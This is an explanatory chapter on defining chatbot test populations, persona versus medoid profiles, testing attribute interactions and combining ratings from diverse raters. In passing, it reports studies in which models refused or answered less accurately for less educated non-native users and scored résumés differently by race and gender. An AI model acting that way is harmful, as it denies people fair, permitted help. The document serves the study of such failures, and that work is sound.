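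The definition of a user also matters for other attributes. Men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots at all (50% and 47%), but 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily. Use varies more by income, from 41% among people with lower incomes to 66% among those with upper incomes. It is 70% among Asian adults, compared with 46% to 49% among white, Hispanic and Black adults, and Gottfried and colleagues found that this pattern held after they accounted for gender, age, income and education. The published rates still break down use by only one attribute at a time.

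Worldwide figures come mostly from AI companies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by June 2026 more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, and users with typically feminine names accounted for most of the use. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) found that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages early that year.

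Combining these traits into one composite, a young woman who doesn't write in English, would hide differences between countries. Messages from users with feminine names clearly outnumber the rest in Brazil, Colombia and Poland, but are heavily outnumbered in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali.

A company's user data also exclude some people and uses, and a team should write those exclusions into its definition. OpenAI leaves out under-18s, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage. Because business accounts and the coding tool Codex are missing, OpenAI thinks the data probably understate business and technical use. Pew's definition instead covers adults living in the United States outside institutions such as prisons, and its interviewers work in English and Spanish.

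Evaluators also have to choose between counting people and counting messages. Suppose 10 heavy users send 50 messages a day each and 90 light users send two each. The heavy users are a tenth of the people but send 74% of the messages. If 1% of the answers to heavy users and 5% of the answers to light users are harmful, then 2.1% of all answers are harmful, but the average user's rate is 4.6%. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to look safe will prefer to report the 2.1%.

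This choice may explain part of a gap in the published data. Quartz reports that users under 26 made up 46% of the data Chatterji and colleagues studied. If about a fifth of American adults are under 30, Pew's figures imply that this group makes up less than a third of American ChatGPT users. The two figures can't be used to check each other, because the first describes conversations around the world and the second describes people in one country.

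Future users are harder to define. Among American adults who don't use chatbots, 5% told Pew they were highly likely to start within a year and another 16% somewhat likely. Together, these two groups make up about 11% of all adults. If all of them started and nobody stopped, newcomers would be about 18% of users a year later.

Such intentions probably deserve caution, because the population of chatbot users has changed quickly. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in the 18 months to February 2026, although Pew changed its question in between. The largest rise, 20 points, was among people aged 30 to 49, and the share among those 65 and over nearly doubled. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that among users whose names could be classified by gender, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% did in July 2025. A test population drawn from the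 early data would have been out of date within 18 months. Even a fixed group of users changes its habits. ChatGPT's users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

A product may affect people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose application a model has ranked or a patient whose doctor asks a chatbot for advice. Recruiting only users would leave these people out, and non-users are unlikely to be a random sample of the public. In a Pew survey, six in ten non-users said lack of interest was a major reason they didn't use chatbots, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. A panel of users is therefore likely to include too few people who distrust chatbots, and a company needs to hear from them if it wants to know whether the public accepts its product.

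A usable definition of the test population fits in one sentence, such as "adults in the United States who sent this chatbot at least one message in English or Spanish in October 2026, counted by person". Unlike "our users", this definition is specific enough for someone to disagree with.

### The case for a single persona, and the case against

Software designers have argued about personas since Alan Cooper popularised them in his 1999 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. Pruitt and Grudin report Cooper's reasoning in *Personas*, a 2003 paper on their work at Microsoft. He argued that designers tend to have a vague or contradictory picture of their users and fill the gaps with people like themselves, so designing for any one outsider is better than designing vaguely for everybody.

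Pruitt and Grudin add that a persona gives a whole team something to refer to. A team reacts faster to "Patrick cannot use the search tool on your web page" than to a remark about a subset of participants in a usability study. The two also argue that people constantly predict how others will behave from partial knowledge, and do the same with fictional characters. When team members hear that Sondra, a persona they know well, has bought a mobile phone, they start to imagine what else will change for her. They may draw little from hearing that 20% of their target users have bought one.

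They started from large market studies and built three to six personas for the most important groups of customers, rather than composites of national averages. Footnotes linked each persona to the evidence. Their largest effort took 22 people about two months. They then visited real users who matched a persona on its main traits to see whether the details matched too. They hadn't formally measured whether any of this improved a product.

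Chapman and Milham (2006), in *The Personas' New Clothes*, replied from the same company, where Chapman had counted more than 200 personas in use. They objected that nobody could tell how many users a persona described or how many fell between personas. Patrick, a fictional small-business owner, had at least 21 attributes. He would describe about 134 people in the United States if each attribute were independent and true of half the population, but nobody knew the real number.

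They also complained that no evidence can refute a persona, because its creators can always reply that the character is fictional. They added that when a persona conflicts with a manager's beliefs, the argument becomes a power struggle. One senior manager tore down posters of a persona that he wanted the team to ignore.

A persona can still be useful if only 134 people resemble it, because it may get engineers to stop designing for themselves. Chapman and Milham allowed for this by explicitly setting aside personas that serve as design inspiration "with no claim to validity". The claim that nothing can refute a persona also seems too strong, since Chapman and colleagues showed two years later how to count the survey respondents who match one.

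So the two sides disagree less than they seem to, and the main problem arises when a persona made for one purpose is used for another, as in Pruitt and Grudin's method for choosing features. They score each feature for each persona from −1 (it harms or annoys the person) to 2 (the person loves it), multiply each score by the persona's share of the market, and add the results. In their example, the personas have weights of 50, 35 and 15. One feature scores −1, 1 and 0, for a total of −15, and they suggest dropping it. With weights of 40, 45 and 15, the total would be +5. A persona used in this calculation therefore needs an accurate prevalence, even if it didn't need one on a poster.

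The same thing happens when a team recruits by persona. Pruitt and Grudin used their personas to select participants for usability tests, and they acknowledged that personas could lead a team to filter out data from anyone who didn't match. The team would then lack data from the users its personas left out, which might have revealed the omission.

A language model can now produce a persona like Patrick in seconds, without the two months of reading or the footnotes. Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, collected 83 prompts from 27 research articles and found that most were for a single persona, nearly always with demographic details.

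### If the team needs one profile

*No Persona is Average*, a page from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, uses a joke to show the problem with averaging people. If half of a product's users are right-handed and half are left-handed, should the persona be "middle-handed"? A team that needs one profile has better options than a composite.

The simplest choice of typical person is the most common cell, meaning the most common combination of attributes. Among American households, it is nearly twice as common as the composite. At least one real person always fits it, and finding it also gives its share of the population. But the most common cell can change when the categories change, and with many attributes it may be both rare and unhelpful. In Los Angeles County, for example, the most common ballot was a blank one.

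Another option is the *medoid*, the real respondent with the smallest total distance to all the others. An example with five invented chatbot users is enough to show how to find it.

| Person | Age | First language | Degree | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 20 | English | no | work |
| Luis | 30 | Spanish | yes | work |
| Marta | 40 | Spanish | no | health |
| Nora | 50 | English | yes | health |
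| Otto | 60 | English | yes | work |

The distance between two people has to put numbers, such as age, and categories, such as first language, on one scale. A common method, which the statistician John Gower proposed, counts a category as 0 if two people match and 1 if they don't. For a number, it divides the difference between them by the range in the data. Ages here span 40 years, and Luis and Otto are 30 years apart, which gives 0.75. Their different first languages add 1, and they match on the rest, so the distance between them is 1.75.

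| | Kim | Luis | Marta | Nora | Otto | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 0 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Luis | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 8.75 |
| Marta | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Nora | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Otto | 2 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 8.5 |

Otto is the medoid, although he is the oldest person in the table. Marta, who has exactly the median age, is the farthest from everyone else. The composite would be a 40-year-old English-speaking graduate who uses the chatbot for work. Its total distance is only 7.5, but no such person exists in the data.

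Otto's lead is small. If the team counts age double, Luis and Nora tie for first place at 10.5 and Otto drops to third with 11. Luis is a 30-year-old Spanish speaker who uses the chatbot for work, and Nora is a 50-year-old English speaker who asks it about health, so the choice of weights can change the profile completely. A team should publish its weights and check whether the medoid stays the same under reasonable changes to them.

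Pruitt and Grudin considered using real people but decided against it. They noted that almost everyone has some behaviour that designers shouldn't focus on, and colleagues may doubt that one person's habits apply to others. An exact record may also identify the respondent, though publishing an age range such as "55 to 64" instead of "60" reduces this risk.

When people fall into distinct groups, one medoid can represent only one of them, so a small set of representatives works better. To choose two, the team finds the pair with the smallest total distance from each person to the nearer of the two. Here the best pair is Otto and Marta, which cuts the total from 8.5 to 5. Otto represents four of the five people and Marta only herself, so their weights are 80% and 20%. Some methods use cluster centres instead, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard count among the "typical" meanings of representative.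 A centre made of averages is still a composite, though of a smaller group.

A team should publish the prevalence of whichever profile it chooses, along with the data, the date and the ranges that counted as a match. If ages within ten years count as matching, Otto's label would read "matches 1 of 5 respondents on all four attributes, and 2 of 5 on at least three". The composite's would read "matches 0 of 5 on all four, and 3 of 5 on at least three". A designer who wants someone to keep in mind might reasonably prefer the composite. An evaluator who suspects that the chatbot fails for a particular combination of attributes should note that no respondent matches the composite on all four.

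## Testing whether combinations change the result

A panel with correct marginals can still give the wrong average when attributes interact, as in the medical chatbot example in the opening section. Some algebra shows how large the error can be, and a small experiment can show whether it matters for a given team.

### When the marginals are enough

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers at a rate of a% to users who have neither of two attributes, such as lacking a degree and having a first language other than English. The rate rises by b points for people with the first attribute, by c points for people with the second, and by a further d points for people with both. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users with each attribute, and p₁₂ is the share with both, then:

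average rate = a + b·p₁ + c·p₂ + d·p₁₂

The shares p₁ and p₂ are marginals. Only p₁₂ depends on the joint distribution, and it drops out if the interaction d is zero. For any number of attributes, if the rate is a sum with one term for each attribute, its average is the sum of the terms' averages, and each of those depends on only one marginal.

A panel with the right marginals but the wrong overlap has an error of:

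error = d × (share with both in the panel − share with both among users)

For the medical chatbot, d was 35 points. In the worst panel, 40% of members had both attributes instead of 10%, so the error was 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 points.

The formula also shows when an interaction can do little harm to the average. If 10% of users have each attribute, at most 10% have both, so even a 20-point interaction can't move the average by more than 2 points. (The people in that cell still get much worse answers, which may matter more than the average does.)

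### A median profile can mislead even without interactions

If the effects of traits are additive, a panel with the correct share of each trait gives the right average failure rate, even if its combinations of traits are wrong. A composite persona can still be wrong. Suppose each of three traits is found in 30% of users, the chatbot fails 2% of the time for users with none of them, and each trait adds 10 percentage points. The average failure rate is 2 + 3 × (10 × 0.3) = 11%, however the traits overlap. The composite takes the majority value for each trait, and 70% of users lack each one, so it has none of them and gives a failure rate of 2%.

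Numerical attributes cause a similar problem. Suppose five patients take 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 medicines, and the failure rate is 2% plus one percentage point for each medicine. The median patient takes one medicine and has a failure rate of 3%, but the average rate across all five is 4%, because the mean number of medicines is two.

Using means instead of medians fixes that example only because the failure rate rises in a straight line. If a chatbot fails 9% of the time for users aged 20 and 70 and 3% for users aged 45, three users of those ages have an average failure rate of 7%. Their mean and median age are both 45, so either kind of composite gives 3%. A composite of medians is guaranteed to give the population average only if the effects are additive, each one follows a straight line, and every attribute's median equals its mean; otherwise, the two match only if errors happen to cancel.

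### Three traits and four populations

Now suppose the three traits interact. The model fails 2% of the time for users with at most one trait and 20% of the time for users with two or three. As before, 30% of users have each trait, so the composite user has none of them, and the model fails 2% of the time for that user.

| How the traits overlap | Users with two or more traits | True failure rate | Users who match the composite |
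|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has more than one | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| The traits are independent | 21.6% | 5.9% | 34% |
| The same 30% have all three | 30% | 7.4% | 70% |
| Everyone with any trait has exactly two | 45% | 10.1% | 55% |

The composite matches only one user in ten in the first population, but it gives exactly the right failure rate. In the third, it matches 70% of users but misses most of the failures. The share of users a persona matches is therefore a poor guide to whether it gives the right answer, because that depends on what happens to the users it doesn't match.

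The failure rate is highest in the last row, where nobody has all three traits. The rate is already 20% for users with two traits, and adding a third doesn't raise it. Adding a trait to a user who has only one does.

A common way of testing is to start with the composite and add one trait at a time. In this example, an evaluator who does this will measure 2% every time and may wrongly conclude that none of the traits matters.

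### How a user's attributes reach a model

A chatbot can't respond to someone's age or education unless something in its input signals it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk and Alarcón, 2026) sorts the possible signals into names and other surface markers, writing style and dialect, and stated identity. A signal can also come from an earlier conversation. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) notes that the chatbot Pi asks for a user's name and that ChatGPT's memory feature can store one.

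These signals aren't interchangeable. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice in which the right answer never depended on race or gender. The study signalled that a user was Black or white, and male or female, through a first name, a stated identity or an earlier conversation. For race, it also rewrote the requests in African American Vernacular English.

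For each signal, the researchers measured how adding it to a request shifted the answers. The shifts had an average correlation of about 0.66 when two signals stood for the same race, but the correlation was about 0.98 when the same kind of signal stood for different races. The choice of signal therefore mattered more than the choice of race. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured.

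Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a similar problem with seven models. They tested 24 combinations of task and attribute for differences between ages, genders or ethnic groups. Only one showed a significant difference when the user's name appeared in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. When the user stated the attribute outright, 20 did. When the cue came from real earlier conversations, which they consider the most natural signal, nine did. A persona that begins "I am a 58-year-old Hispanic woman" therefore mostly tests how models respond to people who introduce themselves that way, which few people do.

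The wording of a request often affects a model's answer more than the group it suggests. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models. When asked to guess users' race, one of them, OLMo2-7B, never guessed "Black" from the dialect, yet its answers to dialect requests showed the largest racial gaps of the three. The reading difficulty of the text predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-5.2, each additional school grade of difficulty was associated with a recommended salary about $254 lower.

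Fluency can have much larger effects. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 190,911 variants of real writing requests. Response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they mirrored the user's vocabulary and style of argument. A person who writes in simple English may therefore get a simpler answer than a fluent writer who wants the same thing.

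The user's goal matters too. Tonneau and colleagues cite a related study that found that the topic of earlier conversation was an important predictor of later advice. Topics also differ between groups, so they can stand in for demographics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines this possibility.

Stored memory can affect answers even when it's irrelevant. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding after removing questions whose answers might reasonably depend on who was asking. Adding a user profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.1% with profiles of socially advantaged users and to 77.4% with profiles of disadvantaged ones. The drop from adding an advantaged profile was about four times the gap between the two kinds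 of profile. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that irrelevant profiles made factual and reasoning answers worse, though OpenAI's models were less affected than Google's Gemini models.

A team choosing what to vary should probably start with how users write, what they know, what they want and what information the product has stored about them. Census categories still matter because they are related to all of these and people sometimes state them. But matching a panel to the census on age and sex does little good if everyone on it writes like a software engineer. Raters are a different case because their backgrounds can change the verdict even when the model has no information about them.

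### Race and gender in automated hiring

The clearest example of an interaction involves job applicants judged by a model, rather than users who talk to it. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They randomized the work experience, education and skills, and gave each applicant a name that suggested a race and gender, so any systematic difference between the groups had to come from the names.

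VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own summary, gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with white men as the starting point:

| | Men | Women | Women's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 | 0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | 0.682 |

If the effects were additive, Black women would score 0.080 points below white men (0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080). They actually scored 0.379 points above white men, the highest of the four groups. The interaction is the difference between the actual and additive results, 0.459 points, which is larger than the gap between white men and any other group.

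According to An, Huang and colleagues' 2024 preprint, Black applicants scored only 0.074 points lower than white applicants overall. That small gap is the average of a penalty for Black men and a bonus for Black women, so an audit of race alone would have nearly missed both effects.

The interaction has little effect on a pool's average score. If half of the applicants are Black and half are female, anywhere from none to half can be Black women, so the overlap can change the average by at most 0.459 × 0.5, or about 0.23 points out of 100. Almost any pool with the right proportions by race and by gender would therefore do for estimating the average. The effect on individual groups is easier to notice. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men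 were 1.4 points less likely.

All five of these older models favoured women and most penalised Black men, but newer models may behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that those released in 2024 or later showed either no racial gap or a reversed one. The gender results followed the same pattern. But the study tested race and gender separately, so a null result for race could hide opposite effects for men and women, much as the average did for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

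*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared each of six combinations of race and gender with a résumé that had no name. The differences varied by model, job type and group, with no consistent direction. One Gemini setting penalised only Black men applying for a human resources job, but this result was exploratory and the study did not correct it for the number of comparisons.

### Worse than either part isn't enough

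People with two attributes can fare worse than people with either one simply because the separate effects add up. If a model fails 2% of the time for people with neither attribute, and each attribute adds 10 percentage points, it fails 12% of the time for people with one and 22% for people with both, without any interaction between the attributes. Audits often report this pattern as an intersectional effect, meaning one specific to a combination of identities, but the pattern alone isn't enough to establish one.

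In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* showed that commercial programs for guessing gender from photographs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. That is a good reason to report results by combination, but a high error rate for one combination doesn't by itself show that skin tone and gender interact.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before science and general-knowledge questions. Accuracy fell most for users who both had little education and weren't native English speakers. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Because the baseline was the version without a biography, the results don't show whether the two disadvantages together did more damage than their separate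 effects would predict.

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the choice of rule makes. They built 150 artificial datasets from real model answers, keeping the effect of each attribute but removing all interactions. Each dataset had 738 pairs of attribute values. The usual rule, even with a significance test, wrongly flagged an average of 66 of them, while a test that compared each pair with an additive prediction wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. When they planted interactions, the additive test found 84% of them, and the usual rule found 32% even after they had fixed its significance test.

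They then created 10,000 fictional people in India with different ages, castes, religions, social classes, gender identities and sexual orientations, and had 13 open models fill in personality and mental-health questionnaires about them. The additive test flagged 3.0% of the pairs, or about 22 per model, and the usual rule flagged 7.1%. Only about nine pairs per model were flagged by both. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation accounted for the most flags in every model.

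Most pairs therefore showed no detectable interaction, and the interactions that did appear were often small. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model scored queer transgender people 0.28 points lower than expected from adding the separate effects of the two labels. Only about half of the flagged pairs were flagged again in a new sample, and some effects changed direction when the researchers reworded the prompts. The additive test also gave at least one false alarm in 20% of the artificial datasets when the researchers rounded the answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire. These results don't show what happens when such people use a chatbot themselves, because the models were describing people rather than answering them.

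### Second-language English with typing errors

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested an interaction closer to everyday use. They used software to rewrite test questions as beginners in English might phrase them, covering eight first languages. They then gave four models each question in four versions: unchanged, in beginner's English, with typing errors, and with both.

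On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, beginner's English lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy by 20.6 points and heavy typing errors lowered it by 19.1. Together they lowered it by 26.9 points, less than 39.7, the sum of the two separate losses. This makes sense because a question the model already gets wrong in beginner's English can't lower accuracy again when typing errors are added.

For ChatGPT-5.2 on the same exam, the losses were about 15.3 and 4.9 points separately and 19.7 together, so the effects were nearly additive. (The paper's text gives an interaction of about 11 points for this model, but its accuracy figures imply only about half a point at the highest rate of typing errors.)

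On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the interaction averaged close to zero (0.1 points), because positive and negative interactions in different conditions largely cancelled out. The standard deviation between conditions was 5.7 points. The direction also depended on the task for ChatGPT-5.2. The combined damage was greater than the sum of the separate effects in a test of multi-turn conversation, but less than the sum in a test of following instructions.

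The beginner's English was artificial and deliberately basic, so the losses for real second-language users are probably smaller. Even so, a team would struggle to predict from the results on one task whether two attributes will interact on another, so it is better off testing its own product.

### Running a pilot

A pilot for interactions needs only a few attributes, ones that the team suspects affect the answers and that plausibly reach the model. The team should test every combination of these attributes with the same number of conversations, even if some combinations are rare among real users. Rahul and colleagues assigned most of their attributes independently, accepting a less realistic population so that they could separate the effects.

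It also helps to use the same questions in every cell, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of the user. Rahul and colleagues' main sample had too few people in 47 combinations of caste and class to test them. When they changed only those two labels on the same fictional people, they found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of 13 models. Different signals of the same attribute can give opposite results, so the pilot should use at least two, such as a stated fact and a writing style.

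In an invented pilot of the medical chatbot, a team varies the user's English and medical knowledge and runs 500 conversations in each cell. It finds these failure rates:

| | Medical knowledge | No medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | 5% | 8% |
| Beginner's English | 9% | 22% |

Beginner's English adds 4 points for people with medical knowledge, and lacking that knowledge adds 3 points for fluent speakers. If the two effects were additive, the rate for people with beginner's English and no medical knowledge would be 12%. The observed rate is 22%, so the estimated interaction is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15.

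With more attributes, the team would fit two regression models, one with a separate effect for each attribute and one that also includes an interaction term for each pair of attributes. If the second model predicts new conversations clearly better, or its interaction terms are clearly different from zero, the combinations matter. When fitted to this table, the model without an interaction is off by 2.5 points in every cell, predicting 19.5% in the last cell and 2.5% for fluent users with medical knowledge.

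Whether two attributes interact can depend on the scale. Logistic regression, which many analysts use for yes/no results, adds effects on the log odds instead of the failure rate. Suppose the failure rate is 2% with neither attribute, and each attribute multiplies the odds of failure by five. The rate is then 9.3% with one attribute and 33.8% with both. A logistic regression would show no interaction, but if the effects on the failure rate were additive, the rate with both would be only 16.5%. The population average depends on the rates, so the team should convert the model's predictions back into percentages before deciding whether the marginals are enough.

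### How large an interaction could the pilot have found?

A pilot that finds no interaction may have been too small. In an experiment with equal groups, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect (the effect of one attribute averaged over the other). *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes that interactions are also about half as large as main effects. Estimating an interaction with the same precision relative to its size then takes 4² = 16 times as much data.

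That assumption won't always hold. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 kinds of interaction and gives a sample size for each. An interaction that reverses an effect can be larger than the main effect. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, the interaction was about six times the average racial gap.

If the chatbot fails about 10% of the time, these are the smallest effects that a pilot with two yes/no attributes has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level:

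| Conversations in each of four cells | Smallest detectable main effect | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4 points | 17 points |
| 500 | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |

The figures assume that every conversation is independent. Asking the same questions in all four cells usually makes the comparison more precise, but asking one question hundreds of times doesn't provide hundreds of independent results. Testing many pairs of attributes also produces false alarms: about 37 at the 5% level if a team tests 738 pairs and none has an interaction. The team should therefore correct for the number of tests and repeat any surprising result with new questions.

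How precise the pilot must be depends on how much error the team can accept. Suppose 30% of the medical chatbot's users write beginner's English and 60% have no medical knowledge. The share with both is between 0% and 30%. With the rates in the invented pilot, the average failure rate is 8% at one end of that range and 11% at the other. That is enough if the team only needs to know whether the rate is below 15%, but to know the rate to within one percentage point, it has to find out how many users have both attributes.

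The same calculation works when the estimated interaction is small. If it is 1 point, with a 95% interval of −4 to 6, the overlap could change the average by up to 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points, and the team can compare that with the error it is willing to accept. The team might then report: "The estimated interaction is 1 point (95% interval −4 to 6). The pilot had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 7.5 points."

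## Whether raters' combined attributes change the verdict

Raters' attributes can interact too, and how much that matters depends partly on how an evaluator turns many ratings into one verdict.

### From ratings to a verdict

Evaluators mostly use three methods to combine ratings. A majority vote takes the label most raters chose, a mean averages numerical scores, and a share gives the percentage of raters who called the answer unsafe. Suppose ten raters score an answer from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extremely harmful), and six give it 0 while four give it 4. By majority vote the answer is safe, and the share calling it unsafe is 40%. The mean is 1.6, which looks like mild harm, although no rater thought the harm was mild.

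The share shows that raters disagreed, but not who disagreed. Breaking the ratings down by one attribute at a time can also hide this. In this invented example, equal numbers of raters from four groups judge the same answer, and the table gives the share of each group who call it unsafe.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 40 and over | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

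Each of the four groups is nearly unanimous, but every total is 50%, so a breakdown by age or gender alone would suggest that all kinds of raters were evenly split. This couldn't happen if the effects of age and gender were additive.

The order in which an evaluator combines judgments also matters. Suppose three raters each judge whether an AI's answer is dangerous, biased or false. One finds it only dangerous, another only biased and the third only false. If the evaluator takes a majority vote on each question, the answer counts as safe, though every rater found something wrong with it. The composite patient in the clinic example was healthy for the same reason. An evaluator can avoid this by working out each rater's overall verdict before combining the verdicts.

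### The DICES dataset

Most safety datasets have used three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups of raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more raters per item in *DICES Dataset*. The raters judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into unsafe replies.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
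| Raters recruited | 123, all in the US | 173, in the US and India |
| Ratings per conversation | 123, or 104 without unreliable raters | 60 to 70 |
| Attributes balanced | race or ethnicity, age group, gender | country, gender |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |

The plan for DICES-350 was to recruit equal numbers of people for each of 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity, but the final pool was less even. After the researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, 49 of the remaining 104 belonged to Generation Z and only 27 to Generation X or older. Thirteen identified as multiracial, which wasn't one of the planned categories. Five racial groups, three age groups and two genders make 30 combinations, with an average of between three and four people in each.

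Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any safety question. About a third of the ratings were unsafe by that rule. The crowd's majority vote differed from a safety expert's verdict on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The majority rule may explain part of this gap, because a conversation that 45% of the crowd called unsafe still counts as safe.

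### How small groups borrow strength

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation in which the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 25 white raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points, and the researchers chose the conversation because it illustrated their point.

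The numbers are even smaller for combinations of attributes. An evaluator could trust each cell's own average, which depends heavily on which three or four people happened to sign up. Or the evaluator could use everyone's average for every cell, which assumes that no cell is different. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between the two, and it takes four steps:

1. Calculate the cell's own average. Say its four raters flagged 63% of conversations as unsafe.
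2. Calculate what the larger groups predict for that cell. The simplest prediction is the average for all raters, say 33%. A better one adds up the separate effects of age, race and gender.
3. Use all the cells together to estimate two spreads: how much raters in the same cell differ from one another (say a standard deviation of 20 points), and how much the true averages of cells differ from the prediction (say 5 points).
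4. Take a weighted average of the first two numbers. For a cell of n raters, its own average gets a weight of n / (n + 20²/5²), or n / (n + 16), and the prediction gets the rest.

The cell with four raters gets a weight of 20%, so its estimate is 0.2 × 63 + 0.8 × 33 = 39%. A cell with 48 raters and the same average would get a weight of 75% and an estimate of about 56%. Statisticians say the small cell "borrows strength" from the larger groups. This usually makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it makes a small cell that really is unusual look more ordinary than it is, which only more raters from that cell can fix.

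A *multilevel model* does the same calculation for many groups at once. Homan and colleagues fitted several to about 101,000 judgements by 252 raters, covering both parts of DICES. They used partial pooling for individual raters and conversations, so that a few harsh ratings from one person don't make that person look extremely harsh. They didn't use partial pooling for demographic combinations. Each combination, such as East Asian women, got its own term in the model with only a weak assumption about its size, so the estimates for small groups are rough.

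### Which effects appear only in combinations

These are some of the interactions from the model fitted to all the data. White raters are the comparison group. A value of 1 means the separate effects of the two attributes account for the ratings, and a value above 1 means people with both attributes flagged more than those effects predict.

| Combination | Estimated interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
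| East Asian women | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
| South Asian women | 1.56 | 0.87 to 2.83 |
| Black women | 0.75 | 0.36 to 1.57 |
| Latina women | 0.97 | 0.51 to 1.87 |
| Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education | 2.64 | 0.65 to 15.4 |

East Asian women flagged fewer conversations than East Asian men, whereas white and South Asian women flagged more than the men in their groups. Only the interval for East Asian women excludes 1. The South Asian interaction has a 94% probability of being above 1 under the model, which Homan and colleagues call strong but is only suggestive. The Indigenous estimate is based on ten people, split between two levels of education, and is compatible with anything from a modest reduction to a fifteenfold increase.

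The model had about 35 terms that combined race with gender, age or education. Even if no combination mattered, one or two of their intervals would probably exclude 1 by chance. The East Asian result appeared again in a second model, which used only conversations that experts had rated for severity, but the two models shared much of their data.

Adding the interactions barely improved the models. The raters' attributes and the round of data collection explained 28% of the variance without the interactions and 30% with them. Once individual raters and conversations were included, the models explained 60% either way. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of model predicted about equally well, and value the interactions mainly for the detail they add.

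The paper's conclusion that race matters only in combination with other factors doesn't fit its own results. In the model without interactions, South Asian raters flagged far more than white raters (ratio 3.1, interval 2.2 to 4.4), and East Asian raters flagged less than white raters (ratio 0.53, interval 0.36 to 0.77). The conclusion seems to come from misreading the model with interactions. In that model, the basic term for race compares only raters in the baseline categories, mainly male graduates in the first round of data collection. An imprecise estimate for that small group doesn't mean that race has no effect overall.

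### Larger and more varied groups of raters

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. They asked them to rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them.

Differences by single attributes were small. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for Generation Z compared with Generation X.

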